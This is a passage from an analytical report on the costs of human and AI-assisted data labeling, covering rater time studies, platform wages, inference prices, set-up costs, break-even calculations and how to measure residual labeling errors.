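
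| | Unassisted | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds | −56% |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds | −10% |
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | about 3.6 times as many |

Zouhar and colleagues report in their abstract that AI assistance cut the time per error from 71 to 31 seconds. But raters spent almost as long on each segment as they did without assistance, and the time per error fell mainly because the number of marked errors rose. GPT-4 had highlighted 1.51 errors per segment before raters saw them, so many of the errors in the assisted count are probably suggestions that a rater left in place. If raters had accepted every false alarm, the time per marked error would have been even lower.

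The 71 seconds is hard to explain, because dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 errors gives about 129. The same calculation with 52 seconds and 1.63 errors gives 32, close to the reported 31. Zouhar and colleagues do not explain the gap. They may have averaged differently, for example over only those segments where the rater marked something.

Some of the additional errors were probably real. When a separate group of experts annotated the same translations with the thorough protocol, they marked 3.37 errors per segment, so the unassisted raters seem to have missed many. Zouhar and colleagues also planted nonsense phrases in some translations without highlighting them. Assisted raters marked 71% of these and unassisted raters 56%. But assisted raters scored the damaged translation lower than the intact one only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted raters.

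The two groups were also different people. The unassisted figures match those of eight bilingual raters in the earlier experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, while the assisted raters were professional translators. A second unassisted group, translators from another vendor, marked 1.00 errors per segment, more than twice as many as the first. So part of the increase from 0.45 to 1.63 may come from the difference in raters. The time comparison is biased against assistance, since the assisted raters each handled fewer segments and had less chance to speed up.

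The right unit depends on what the buyer will use. Someone who wants translation errors to train a model on could reasonably pay per error, provided the errors are real. The conference wants to rank the systems and uses the marked errors only to compute scores, so its cost is the rater time needed for a ranking it can trust.

Zouhar and colleagues drew random subsets of the annotations and checked how often they ranked the systems in the same order as the full set. They say, for example, that about 2,000 assisted annotations would be as accurate as 2,500 unassisted ones. At 52 seconds per assisted annotation and 58 per unassisted one, that is roughly 29 hours instead of 40, a saving of 28%. The estimated saving in rater time from this experiment is therefore 56% per error, 10% per segment or 28% for equally accurate rankings.

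Skipping some segments altogether can save more rater time. GPT-4 highlighted nothing in about 24% of the segments, and in nearly nine out of ten of these the rater added nothing either. Giving all the segments without highlights a perfect score, with no human review, changed the order of only one of 78 pairs of systems. The saving in hours is probably a little below 24%, since a clean segment should take less time than one with errors to correct.

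The 28% figure is less certain than the 10% figure, because the test compares each protocol only with itself. If the AI steers every rater towards the same mistake, the small subsets and the full set will agree, and the protocol will look reliable. GPT-4's judgments also scored very well on this test. Both GPT-4 and the assisted raters ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour systems that share the assistant's underlying model, and they suggest drawing the highlights from two different models.

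### When assistance saves no time

Schroeder and colleagues registered their design and hypotheses in advance, including that suggestions would make raters faster. They recruited 410 crowd workers on Prolific and collected over 7,000 annotations. The workers labeled quotations from recorded community conversations, 200 about health and vaccine decisions in New York and 200 about the concerns of marginalised communities in Boston. They decided which themes from a fixed list, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "housing affordability", applied to each quotation. Nearly every quotation received labels from at least five people in each condition, and each person took part in only one condition.

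Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of themes chosen by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, either as text below the quotation or as answers already highlighted in the form. One version of the text told workers that the suggestions came from AI.

| Conversations | Suggestions | Seconds per quotation |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, already highlighted | 66.2 |
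| New York | GPT-4, as text | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, as text, with AI named as the source | 78.8 |
| New York | Llama, as text | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, as text | 84.4 |

Every assisted group was slower than the unassisted group for the same conversations. Schroeder and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that only assisted workers had to answer an additional question about how helpful and accurate the suggestions were for each quotation. This question could account for the whole gap of about 12 seconds in the highlighted condition, and without it, highlighted answers might have saved a little time. It can't explain why workers who read the GPT-4 suggestions as text took another 12 seconds, since both groups answered it. Schroeder and colleagues point out that users of SenseMate, an earlier AI tool for similar work, also took longer with suggestions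 than without.

The suggestions changed the labels far more than the labeling time. For the New York conversations, the themes that at least three of five workers had chosen for a quotation overlapped with GPT-4's list by an average of 40% when workers had seen no suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they had. Unassisted workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, while workers who saw GPT-4's text applied it to 19. An analyst would draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels about why people got vaccinated.

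The difference between the labels also matters to anyone who uses them to test a model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted majority vote and 0.79 against the vote of workers who had seen its suggestions. Nobody can say which set is correct, because reasonable people disagree about these themes. But the two sets clearly differ, so comparing seconds per label doesn't show which is more useful for the time spent. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, and they failed the understanding checks about as often as the others.

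The AI saved a little time on translations but none here. One likely explanation is that translation raters spend much of their time scanning for errors, which highlighting can shorten. Workers who assign themes have to read the whole quotation anyway, and a list of suggestions gives them more to read and weigh. The difference in payment may matter too. Schroeder and colleagues think workers with other incentives might approve suggestions more quickly, which would reduce the time per label and probably make the labels even more like the model's.

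### Which average a budget needs

Suppose a rater labels five answers with and without AI. The AI halves the time on the four short answers, but the long one takes five minutes longer because the rater has to check a long draft.

| Item | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer 1 | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | −50% |
| Short answer 2 | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | −50% |
| Short answer 3 | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | −50% |
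| Short answer 4 | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | −50% |
| Long answer | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | +25% |
| Total | 24 minutes | 27 minutes | +12.5% |

The five percentage changes average −35%, so a researcher could truthfully report that AI cut the time per item by 35% on average, even though the total time rose by 12.5%, from 24 minutes to 27. The total is the right figure for a budget because the developer pays for every minute of work. The changes for individual items are still useful because they show that the developer should switch the AI off for long answers, which would bring the total down to 22 minutes.

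Averaging per-item time ratios can also show a slowdown when total time is unchanged. If AI cuts one item from 10 minutes to 5 and raises another from 5 to 10, the total stays at 15 minutes. But the ratios of assisted to unassisted time are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so the work appears to take 25% longer with AI. The ratios of unassisted to assisted time also average 1.25, so the work appears to take 25% longer without AI too.

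Savings estimated from median times depend on how the medians are calculated. Kocmi and colleagues used medians to limit the effect of raters' breaks when they compared error span annotation with the thorough expert protocol. When they pooled all the raters, the median time per segment was 38 seconds for the expert protocol and 29 for error span annotation, a saving of 23%. When they averaged the raters' individual medians from the same data, the figures were 49 and 34 seconds, and they reported a saving of 32%. The results differ because raters who do many segments have more influence on the pooled median, while the average of medians counts every rater equally.

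Neither figure can be used directly in a budget. Multiplying 29 seconds by the 2,691 segments gives about 22 hours. Zouhar and colleagues report 58 seconds per segment, presumably as a mean, for what appears to be the same unassisted work, which gives about 43 hours. A median doesn't reflect how long the slowest segments take, though the developer still has to pay for that time. A mean does, but it also includes any breaks that the timer recorded. It is better to set a rule for removing breaks before looking at the results, then add up the remaining time.

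Totals can also mislead when a few long items account for most of the time. In the simulations by Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya, labeling the most uncertain items took 58% longer on average than labeling randomly picked ones. Nearly all of the difference came from one collection of film reviews, the longest texts in the set, which took 538 minutes rather than 230. The other five collections averaged 71 minutes for uncertain items and 67 for random ones. The 58% figure is therefore of little use to a developer who labels short posts, and a pilot can predict the hours of a full job only if it has about the same mix of short and long items.

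## Wages, model inference and set-up costs

Calculating the cost of rater time requires an hourly rate, and more than one rate can apply to the same person. A doctor might receive $130 for an hour of labeling while the developer pays a vendor $200 for that hour. If the doctor is hard to replace, the hour may be worth more than either figure.

### Pay, price and the value of an hour elsewhere

Vendors keep part of what AI developers pay. Mercor's first client paid $500 a week for a software developer. Mercor passed on roughly 70% and kept the rest as a fee, according to Fortune (2025). The split seems to have changed little. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts contractors' share of Mercor's gross revenue at 60–70%. At that split, a doctor who receives $130 an hour costs the AI developer between $186 and $217.

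Prolific charges a fee on top of workers' pay. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers £9 an hour to label TikTok comments, plus a fee to Prolific of one third of that pay. Each hour of labelling therefore cost them £12, or about $16.

The cost per label should use the vendor's price for a doctor's work, since that is what the developer spends. Comparing the doctor's pay with the full bill for inference understates the doctor's cost by 30–40%.

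The value of an expert's time in other work is a separate figure. In *Physician*, a listing for a half-hour survey about doctors' work, Mercor sets pay in proportion to physicians' normal earnings, which it gives as about $127.85 an hour. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who joined Mercor about a year ago, told Fast Company that his hourly pay there matches his pay as a doctor, according to Dagens PS. Clinical pay probably sets a rough floor under what developers have to offer doctors. It understates what the hour is worth to patients or a hospital, but the developer doesn't pay them for it.

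### What raters earn

Most published figures are the rates companies advertise to new applicants, and fewer are reported earnings. According to Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing, now closed, most contracts for biotech scientists "have paid" $110 to $125 an hour. Dagens PS gives both kinds of figure, as does Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper summarising a New York Times report from this year.

| Work | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure | Source |
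|---|---|---|---|
| Simple labeling tasks | 12–25 | Mercor's summary of pay data from job sites | Dagens PS |
| AI trainers of all kinds | 31 on average | Mercor's summary of pay data from job sites | Dagens PS |
| Generalists who check AI search results | about 50 | Reported earnings | Al Bayan |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 60–150 | Advertised | Dagens PS |
| Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer | from about 80 | Reported by the worker | Dagens PS |
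| Finance professionals at Mercor | 60–180 | Advertised | Dagens PS |
| Biotech scientists at Mercor | 110–125 | Past pay, reported by the company | Mercor |
| Doctors at Mercor | 110–250 | Advertised | Dagens PS |
| Consultants and investment bankers at Surge AI | 300–500 | Advertised | Al Bayan |

Mercor's average hourly rate is uncertain. The company's homepage gives an average contracted rate of $91 an hour, and its page for experts gives $111. The New York Times reported about $105, and Foody told Fast Company it was around $125. The highest figure is 37% above the lowest. The figures may come from different months, or some may be averaged over contracts and others over hours worked.

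The headline rates apply to very few people. The $1,000 an hour in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is a rate for the top of the market. Al Bayan reports that some Surge AI listings for partners at venture capital firms reached that level.

The same profession can also cost very different amounts on different platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks these companies' public job boards and covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For medicine and nursing, the median advertised rate was $180 at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. For law, it was $141 at IXO and $20 at RWS TrainAI. Part of the gap is because the platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 for law, medicine and finance, against $24 at Volga Partners.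 Those categories mix specialists with assistants, so a developer needs a quote for the exact qualification.

Workers often earn less per hour than advertised. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, reported in April that a company was recruiting Swedish-speaking labelers by promising €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked through a broker for a leading AI lab. The client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. She also waited unpaid at her screen for new tasks. Her billed hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks.

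Unpaid waiting lowers the developer's invoice, but some of the savings can be lost later. In April, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid queue time. Raters who lose their pay if they exceed the time limit also have a strong reason to accept an AI's draft without checking it.

### Why scarcity can matter more than the wage

Foody's claim that demand is three to four times Mercor's supply has some support. LinkedIn has been testing its own marketplace for AI training work, which pays up to $150 an hour. Gold cites an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, who values the market for this kind of work at $17 billion or more.

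Other figures make a general shortage of experts harder to believe. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, while the New York Times put the number of contractors at about 30,000. Mercor says it accepts only 1–2% of applicants. On Victoria's project, the workforce tripled and tasks disappeared within seconds. Demand in a field can also fall once a model has learned the skill. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said she had to correct the model much less after a few weeks. Certain specialists are probably scarce at times, but many other people with degrees probably are not.

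When expert time is scarce, the hourly rate understates the cost of a label. Suppose a developer can get only 100 hours of a cardiologist's time this month, at $200 an hour, and has two jobs that could each use all of it. An hour of her labeling is worth $600 to the developer on a safety test because it prevents expensive mistakes. An hour spent on training data therefore costs the developer $600, the value lost on the safety test. A ten-minute label for the training data costs $100, although the invoice shows $33.

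AI assistance is worth more when the cardiologist's hours are scarce. If it saves her two minutes per label, the saving is about $7 at the invoice price and $20 at the scarcity price. A developer might even choose an assisted non-expert who costs more per label than she does, to free her hours.

Money often cannot fix a shortage of experts in the time available. One Mercor listing for medical specialists requires at least 20 hours a week for six weeks. A doctor who works 120 hours over that period and takes 10 minutes per item labels 720 items, so labeling 7,200 items in six weeks takes ten such doctors. The shortage also limits what researchers can attempt. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) wanted expert labels for an easy and a hard version of the same task. They didn't have enough expert time for both, so the expert labeled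 only the hard version, and they derived the easy version's labels from those.

### When an assisted non-expert costs less

Let the developer pay pₑ an hour for an expert who takes time tₑ per item, and pₙ an hour for an assisted non-expert who takes time tₙ. The assistance costs m per item in inference. Before counting errors, the assisted non-expert is cheaper when

pₙtₙ + m < pₑtₑ

Dividing both sides by pₙtₑ gives the condition on the time ratio:

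tₙ/tₑ < pₑ/pₙ − m/(pₙtₑ)

If inference is cheap, the last term nearly disappears, and the non-expert can take longer than the expert by a factor of up to the ratio of the expert's hourly price to the non-expert's. The vendor's share cancels out if it is the same for both.

A doctor paid $130 an hour earns 2.6 times as much as a generalist paid $50. If the vendor pays workers 65% of what it charges, the developer pays $200 an hour for the doctor and $77 for the generalist. A label that takes the doctor ten minutes costs $33.33, and the generalist can spend up to 26 minutes on the same item before costing as much. Adding $0.30 per item for inference lowers that limit only to 25.8 minutes, while adding $5 would lower it to about 22.

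The margin is much smaller for a lawyer at $60 an hour, near the bottom of Mercor's advertised range. The lawyer costs 1.2 times as much per hour as the same generalist, so using a generalist who takes 12 minutes on an item the lawyer finishes in ten saves nothing. The doctor costs 12.5 times as much per hour as Hakimi and colleagues' crowd workers. A crowd worker could spend two hours on an item that takes the doctor ten minutes and still cost slightly less, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on errors.

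Repeated labelling and referrals to the expert both reduce the time a generalist can spend on each item. If three generalists vote on every item, each can spend at most 87% of the time the doctor takes, or 40% of the time the lawyer takes. If a generalist passes one difficult item in five to the doctor, the limit falls by 20%, from about 26 minutes to 21, because the developer also pays for the doctor's label on those items.

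Assistance for an expert pays for itself if the minutes it saves, multiplied by the expert's price per minute, exceed m. At $200 an hour, a doctor's minute costs $3.33, so a 36-cent draft has to save only six or seven seconds. For a crowd worker at $16 an hour, it would have to save 81 seconds.

### What a model's label costs

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They usually set one price for the tokens the model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. The inference cost of an item is

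m = k(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes in one run, q₁ and q₂ are the prices per token, and k is the number of runs. Any fees for web searches come on top.

Model inference was cheap in Hakimi and colleagues' study of hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The comments are short, and the model ran once on each, reading about 310 tokens and writing about 80. At OpenAI's half-price rate for batch requests, which it answers within 24 hours, labelling 25,974 comments cost $28, or about $0.001 per label.

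The human labels cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or $0.083 each, about 77 times as much as a model label. Part of that gap comes from repeated labeling. Three or six people labeled each of the 1,200 comments in the reference set, and one person labeled each of the other 3,800. The $416 therefore bought 8,150 judgments at about 5 cents each, closer to 47 times the cost of one model run. The human price also depends on how fast the crowd workers were. They were paid for 26 hours in total, or about 11 seconds per judgment. If each comment had taken a minute, a judgment would have cost about 27 cents.

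Hakimi and colleagues then trained small classifiers, programs that sort new comments, on each set of labels. On three of the four types of classifier they tried, 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels gave better results than 3,800 human ones. The largest gap was 0.771 against 0.726, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This does not mean that the model's individual labels were better, since the crowd agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 61% of the comments it had marked as hostile. In training, a large number of cheap labels can make up for some of their errors.

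Donhauser and colleagues estimated costs for a task with longer prompts, in which raters read sentences from German restaurant reviews and recorded the sentiment towards aspects such as food, service and prices. For the model's labels, they ran Gemma 3, an open model from Google, five times on each sentence and kept the annotations that appeared in most runs. They budgeted about 10,000 tokens per sentence and assumed that running the model on their own hardware costs at most $0.25 per million tokens, which gives $0.0025 per sentence.

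Donhauser and colleagues then priced the same tokens at the rates of GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, though they did not use it to label anything. It charges $21 per million tokens read and $168 per million written, which gave an estimate of about $0.36 per sentence, 144 times the cost of the open model. Three crowd workers cost £0.41 per sentence, or about $0.55 at Hakimi and colleagues' exchange rate. Both model figures are estimates, not billed amounts.

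A GPT-5.2 Pro label on a restaurant review sentence costs more than 300 times as much as a GPT-5.2 label on TikTok, because it takes about 25 times as many tokens and each token costs about 13 times as much on average. The cost of an AI label is therefore hard to interpret without the model, the prompt length and the number of runs.

### How the gap closes

Inference cost is proportional to the number of runs. Gemma's limit was 4,096 tokens per run, so the 10,000 tokens presumably cover all five runs, and one run would cost about 7 cents at GPT-5.2 Pro's prices. Fifty runs, the number Jain and colleagues used for fact-checking, would cost $3.60 before any web search, more than six times what the three crowd workers cost. At the open model's price, fifty runs would cost 2.5 cents.

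Long reasoning has a similar effect because the model writes its reasoning as tokens, and providers charge the most for those. Hakimi and colleagues also labeled the TikTok comments with Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. At a hardware rental price of $2.79 per processor hour, the job would have cost about $7 without reasoning, for 2.5 hours, and about $73 with reasoning, for 26 hours. The higher figure is 2.6 times the GPT-5.2 bill. On 136 comments, the model reached its limit of 16,384 tokens before it gave a usable answer, so the computation produced no label.

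At GPT-5.2 Pro's rates, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1.68. The same money would buy about 33 of the TikTok judgments from crowd workers, or 30 seconds of a doctor's time at $200 an hour. Heavy inference can therefore cost more than crowd work and still be cheap compared with an expert.

Search adds text for the model to read, and the model doesn't always search where it should. Hartmann tested models on the same Reddit comments as the human raters and let GPT-5 open the surrounding discussion thread. When it wasn't told to do this sparingly, GPT-5 opened the thread for 106 comments, but Hartmann had marked only 28 of those as needing it. GPT-5 was right 84% of the time when it opened the thread and 94% when it didn't. The search may not have caused the extra errors, because the comments GPT-5 looked up may have been harder. But most of the lookups added cost for comments that Hartmann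 thought were already clear.

The half-price batch service suits drafts that a developer prepares overnight. A rater who requests a draft while working needs it within seconds, so the developer pays the full rate.

### Why an API price is not the full cost

Prices are easy to find for an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a provider's model, but Hartmann objects to treating them as the cost of labeling. He points to linguists who labeled over 140,000 lines of text with GPT-5 for $104 in fees and presented this as proof that large projects are affordable. Hartmann argues that AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss, so a university that ran the models itself would pay more. For that reason, he refuses to put a dollar figure on his own use of models. His evidence for the loss dates from 2024, and prices and running costs have changed since,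 but a budget for several years of labeling should allow for a price rise. The invoice also leaves out energy and water use.

Fees also leave out the wages of the engineers or researchers who write the prompt, check the output and repeat failed runs. Hakimi and colleagues note that a lab with its own processors pays only for electricity on each extra label, but the lab also had to buy the processors, and a job that occupies them for a day delays other jobs. The same is true of a developer that labels with its own model.

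Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries. The inference figure covers everything its staff do with AI, and the salary figure excludes contractors, who together receive more than $4 million a day.

### Set-up as a fixed cost

The cost of setting up assisted review doesn't depend on how many labels are collected. It covers written guidelines, reference labels, a working prompt, an interface that shows the AI's output to the rater, and a validation test before anyone relies on the results.

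Call the extra set-up cost F. Let c₁ be the cost per label without assistance and c₂ the lower cost with it. For N items, the assisted protocol is cheaper in total when F + c₂N < c₁N, which means

N > F/(c₁ − c₂)

Suppose set-up costs $15,000 and each label from an assisted non-expert costs $16.70 less than one from an unassisted expert, as in the earlier invented example. The break-even volume is then about 900 items.

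The $15,000 could consist of these parts:

| Set-up item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 200 items, two experts each, 10 minutes at $120 an hour | $8,000 |
| Prompt and interface | 40 hours at $100 an hour | $4,000 |
| Guidelines | 20 expert hours at $120 an hour | $2,400 |
| Trial runs and validation | | $600 |

F should include only the extra cost of assistance. Unassisted experts need guidelines too, and Hakimi and colleagues gave the model the same guidelines as the crowd workers, word for word. Leaving out the $2,400 guideline cost lowers the break-even volume to about 750 items.

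Reference labels are the largest set-up cost, and 200 of them give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If assisted non-experts got 7% of those items wrong, their true error rate could easily be anywhere from 3.5% to 10.5%. Using 800 reference labels would halve that uncertainty, but it would add $24,000 and raise the break-even volume to about 2,300 items.

The saving per label matters as much as the set-up cost. Replacing a crowd worker's 5-cent judgment with a model's label saves about 5 cents, so recovering the same $15,000 set-up cost would take 300,000 labels. Elaborate set-up is therefore much easier to justify for expert work than for short, simple items.

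Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok project had a far smaller set-up, but it still cost more than the inference. The 1,200 reference comments took 4,350 of the 8,150 human judgments, or about $222 of their $416 cost, which is eight times the GPT-5.2 bill. Counting the reference set and a $6 filter that removed comments on other subjects, the model's labels cost about $256, against $416 for the human labels and the same reference set. The model also produced more than six times as many training labels. Even so, the difference in total cost is much smaller than 77 to 1.

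Both totals leave out some set-up work. In a first pilot, people answered a single question about whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and they agreed so little that Hakimi and colleagues redesigned the task around two questions. They excluded such design costs because these were about the same for people and models. They also had an outside expert relabel 120 of the reference comments to check that the crowd's majority label was good enough to serve as the standard. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of them.

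Additional errors raise the break-even volume. In the invented example, the assisted non-expert gets three more items wrong per hundred than the expert, so the net saving per item is $16.70 − 0.03L, where L is the cost of a wrong label. If a wrong label costs $100, the net saving is $13.70 per item and recovers the set-up cost after about 1,100 items. If it costs $400, this takes about 3,200 items. At $557 or more, the saving never recovers the set-up cost.

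### Paying for set-up again

A developer pays part of the set-up cost again whenever the model changes, because the accuracy measured for the old version may not hold for the new one. Models change often. Hartmann tested more than 40 combinations of model and prompt, and while he worked on the paper, newer models kept replacing human raters among the ten most accurate participants. He also warns that commercial providers may change a model's settings without announcing it, whereas an open model that a lab runs itself stays the same until the lab replaces it.

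The cost of re-validation depends on whether the old reference labels still apply. If the items are of the same kind and only the assistant has changed, the developer can have non-experts label the 200 reference items again with the new assistant. That costs $660 at $3.30 per item, which the developer recovers within 40 items.

If the items have changed too, for example because a new chatbot writes longer answers, the developer also needs new reference labels, which brings the bill to $8,660. AI assistance then saves money only if the developer labels more than about 520 items per version of the chatbot. A developer that labels 5,000 answers per version would easily recover the cost, but a team that labels 300 would spend less by having the experts work alone.

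## Measuring and pricing the errors that remain

Developers can read wages, inference fees and most set-up costs off an invoice. To estimate the residual error rate, they have to pay someone to check a sample, and the checker can be wrong too. The choice between the expert and the assisted non-expert is very sensitive to this rate. In the earlier invented example, one more error per hundred from the expert raises the break-even price per error from $557 to $835, while a 5% rise in the expert's hourly rate raises it only to $590.

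### Agreement and correctness

Agreement between raters is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Agreement with a reference label is the share of items on which a rater's label matches the one researchers treat as correct. A label is correct if it is true, and neither measure guarantees that. Raters who rely on the same misleading web page can all give the same wrong label, and if the fact-checkers who set the reference label relied on that page too, the raters will also match the reference.

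Reference labels are wrong fairly often. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) sampled 160 examples from each of four public datasets in which people had marked whether one text was factually consistent with another. Four language models relabeled the examples. Where their combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that the original label was wrong on 6% of examples in the cleanest dataset and 21% in the worst. In the worst dataset, the models' combined label differed from the original on 34% of examples, and the researchers sided with the models in about six in ten of those cases. Correcting the labels raised the models' reported performance by up to 15%.

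Those error rates are minimums for the samples. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so any mistake the models share with the original raters remains and counts as a correct answer for the models.

Mistakes in the reference distort a cost comparison less than one might expect, provided they are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. With two possible labels, a rater who is wrong on a share e of items and a reference that is wrong on a share r will disagree on

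e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

If the reference is wrong 5% of the time, an expert with a true error rate of 4% appears to have a rate of 8.6%, and an assisted non-expert with a true rate of 7% appears to have a rate of 11.3%. A buyer with a 5% limit would therefore wrongly reject the expert. But the gap between the two shrinks only from 3 points to 2.7, which raises the break-even price from $557 to about $619.

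As raters and models improve, reference mistakes account for a larger share of the disagreements. When a model is wrong on 12% of items, the same reference causes about 28% of its disagreements with the model. When the model is wrong on 1%, the reference causes 84%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three sets of physics problems drawn from public sources. Its audit traced 148 of 152 cases to a faulty question, answer or automatic grader, and only four to the model.

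### When qualified experts disagree

For some items there is no single correct label. Suppose 70% of qualified doctors would call a chatbot's answer safe and 30% would call it unsafe. Two doctors chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always labels the answer "safe" will agree with a random doctor 70% of the time. By this measure it scores higher than the doctors, although it has no information they lack and has removed the minority view from the data.

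Disagreement on this scale is common. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) includes datasets in which experts agreed with each other 66% of the time when comparing pairs of chatbot conversations and 69% of the time when judging the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. Claiming a 4% error rate for a protocol makes little sense on such tasks.

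The developer should first find out why the experts disagree. Unclear instructions can be the cause, as in the projects of Hartmann and of Hakimi and colleagues, and rewriting the instructions may remove much of the disagreement. If the experts still differ after that, the developer can keep all of their labels and count a label as an error only if few or no experts would defend it. This makes the reference labels more expensive, since five doctors at $20 each come to $100 per item. Even five doctors can't reliably show whether a minority view is held by 5% of doctors or 20%.

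### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test for deciding whether a model may replace human raters when no reference labels exist. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. For example, three doctors and the model might each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe.

1. Leave out one doctor. For each answer, calculate what share of the other two doctors chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as the doctor left out.
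2. Count the answers on which the model's share is at least as high as the doctor's, then the answers on which the doctor's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. If the model does better on 10 answers, the doctor does better on 18 and they tie on 72, the model scores 82% and the doctor 90%.
3. Subtract a credit, ε, from the doctor's score, because the doctor costs more. With ε = 0.2, the doctor's 90% becomes 70%. A paired t-test then shows whether the model's 82% is significantly above 70%. Here it is, with a p-value of about 0.012.
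4. Repeat this for each of the other doctors. Three tests give three chances of a false positive, so a standard correction demands smaller p-values.
5. Count the doctors whom the model beat. If they are at least half of the group, the model passes.

If all three doctors had these counts, the model would pass. With a credit of 0.1, it would fail because it would have to be significantly better than 80%. Calderon and colleagues use a credit of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

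When the remaining raters are always right, the gap between the two scores equals the gap between the two error rates, so the credit, ε, is the additional error that the developer will accept for a cheaper label. By the break-even formula, ε should equal the saving per label divided by the price of an error. In the invented example, using the model instead of the expert saves $19.70 per label, so a credit of 0.2 fits an error price of about $100. If a wrong label costs $1,000, the credit should be about 0.02. Calderon and colleagues choose the credit by type of rater, so a developer who uses their 0.2 for labels about drug doses is accepting far more error than the saving justifies.

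The study tested six models on ten datasets. The strongest were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Every model failed on two of the datasets when the prompt contained no worked examples. With four labeled examples in the prompt, two models passed on one of those datasets, a collection of rated summaries. Results also varied within a single dataset. For images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric. A developer should therefore test each kind of judgment separately.

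The test measures agreement, so a model that shares its raters' mistakes will pass it. But if the remaining doctors contradict each other, even a good model will probably fail, because it is hard to establish who matches them better.

The original test was designed for raters who all label the same items, which is awkward for large projects that divide the items among many people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether the labels in the mixed set agree with each other about as well as those in the all-human set. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the real cases.

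### Reference labels made with the same AI

The calculation with a 5% reference error assumed that the reference and the raters make unrelated mistakes. That assumption fails if the people who set the reference labels used the same AI as the raters. Suppose the reference is wrong on 3% of items, and the assisted non-experts are wrong on the same items because both groups accepted the same bad AI suggestions.

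| | True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted expert | 4% | 6.8% |
| Assisted non-expert | 7% | 4.0% |

The assisted non-expert now appears both cheaper and more accurate than the expert. A developer who believed these figures would not hire the expert at any error price, although the expert is the better choice when an error is priced above $557.

In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 scored far higher against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions than against labels from workers who had not, so suggestions can have a large effect on labels. The experiment's understanding checks did not detect this effect. They used quotations and themes on which nearly all workers had agreed in a pilot, and suggestions probably have the least influence where the answer is obvious. Workers rated the suggestions, on average, between "somewhat" and "overall"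 helpful.

People should set reference labels before they see any AI output. Lijo recommends that auditors check finished work from the assisted and unassisted groups without knowing which group produced it. This costs more than asking experts to approve a model's draft, but the extra cost is worth paying because every later comparison depends on these labels.

### How many labels to audit

Even perfect reference labels leave uncertainty, because the developer can check only a sample. Suppose the developer audits 500 labels from each protocol and finds error rates of 4% and 7%. The standard error of the difference is

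√(0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.07 × 0.93/500) ≈ 1.44 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. Dividing the $16.70 saving by each end of that range gives a break-even price from about $290 to over $9,000. At the earlier price of $40 per reference label, the developer has spent $40,000 on 1,000 labels and still can't tell whether the expert is worth hiring when a wrong label costs $1,000.

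Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 4,000 labels per protocol, and the reference labels would cost $320,000. The break-even price would then lie between about $420 and $835.

Labeling the same items under both protocols is much cheaper. Suppose the expert and the non-expert are both wrong on 3% of the items, only the non-expert is wrong on 4%, and only the expert is wrong on 1%. The error rates are still 7% and 4%, but the items that both get wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. With 500 shared items, the difference ranges from about 1.1 to 4.9 points and the break-even price from about $340 to $1,580.

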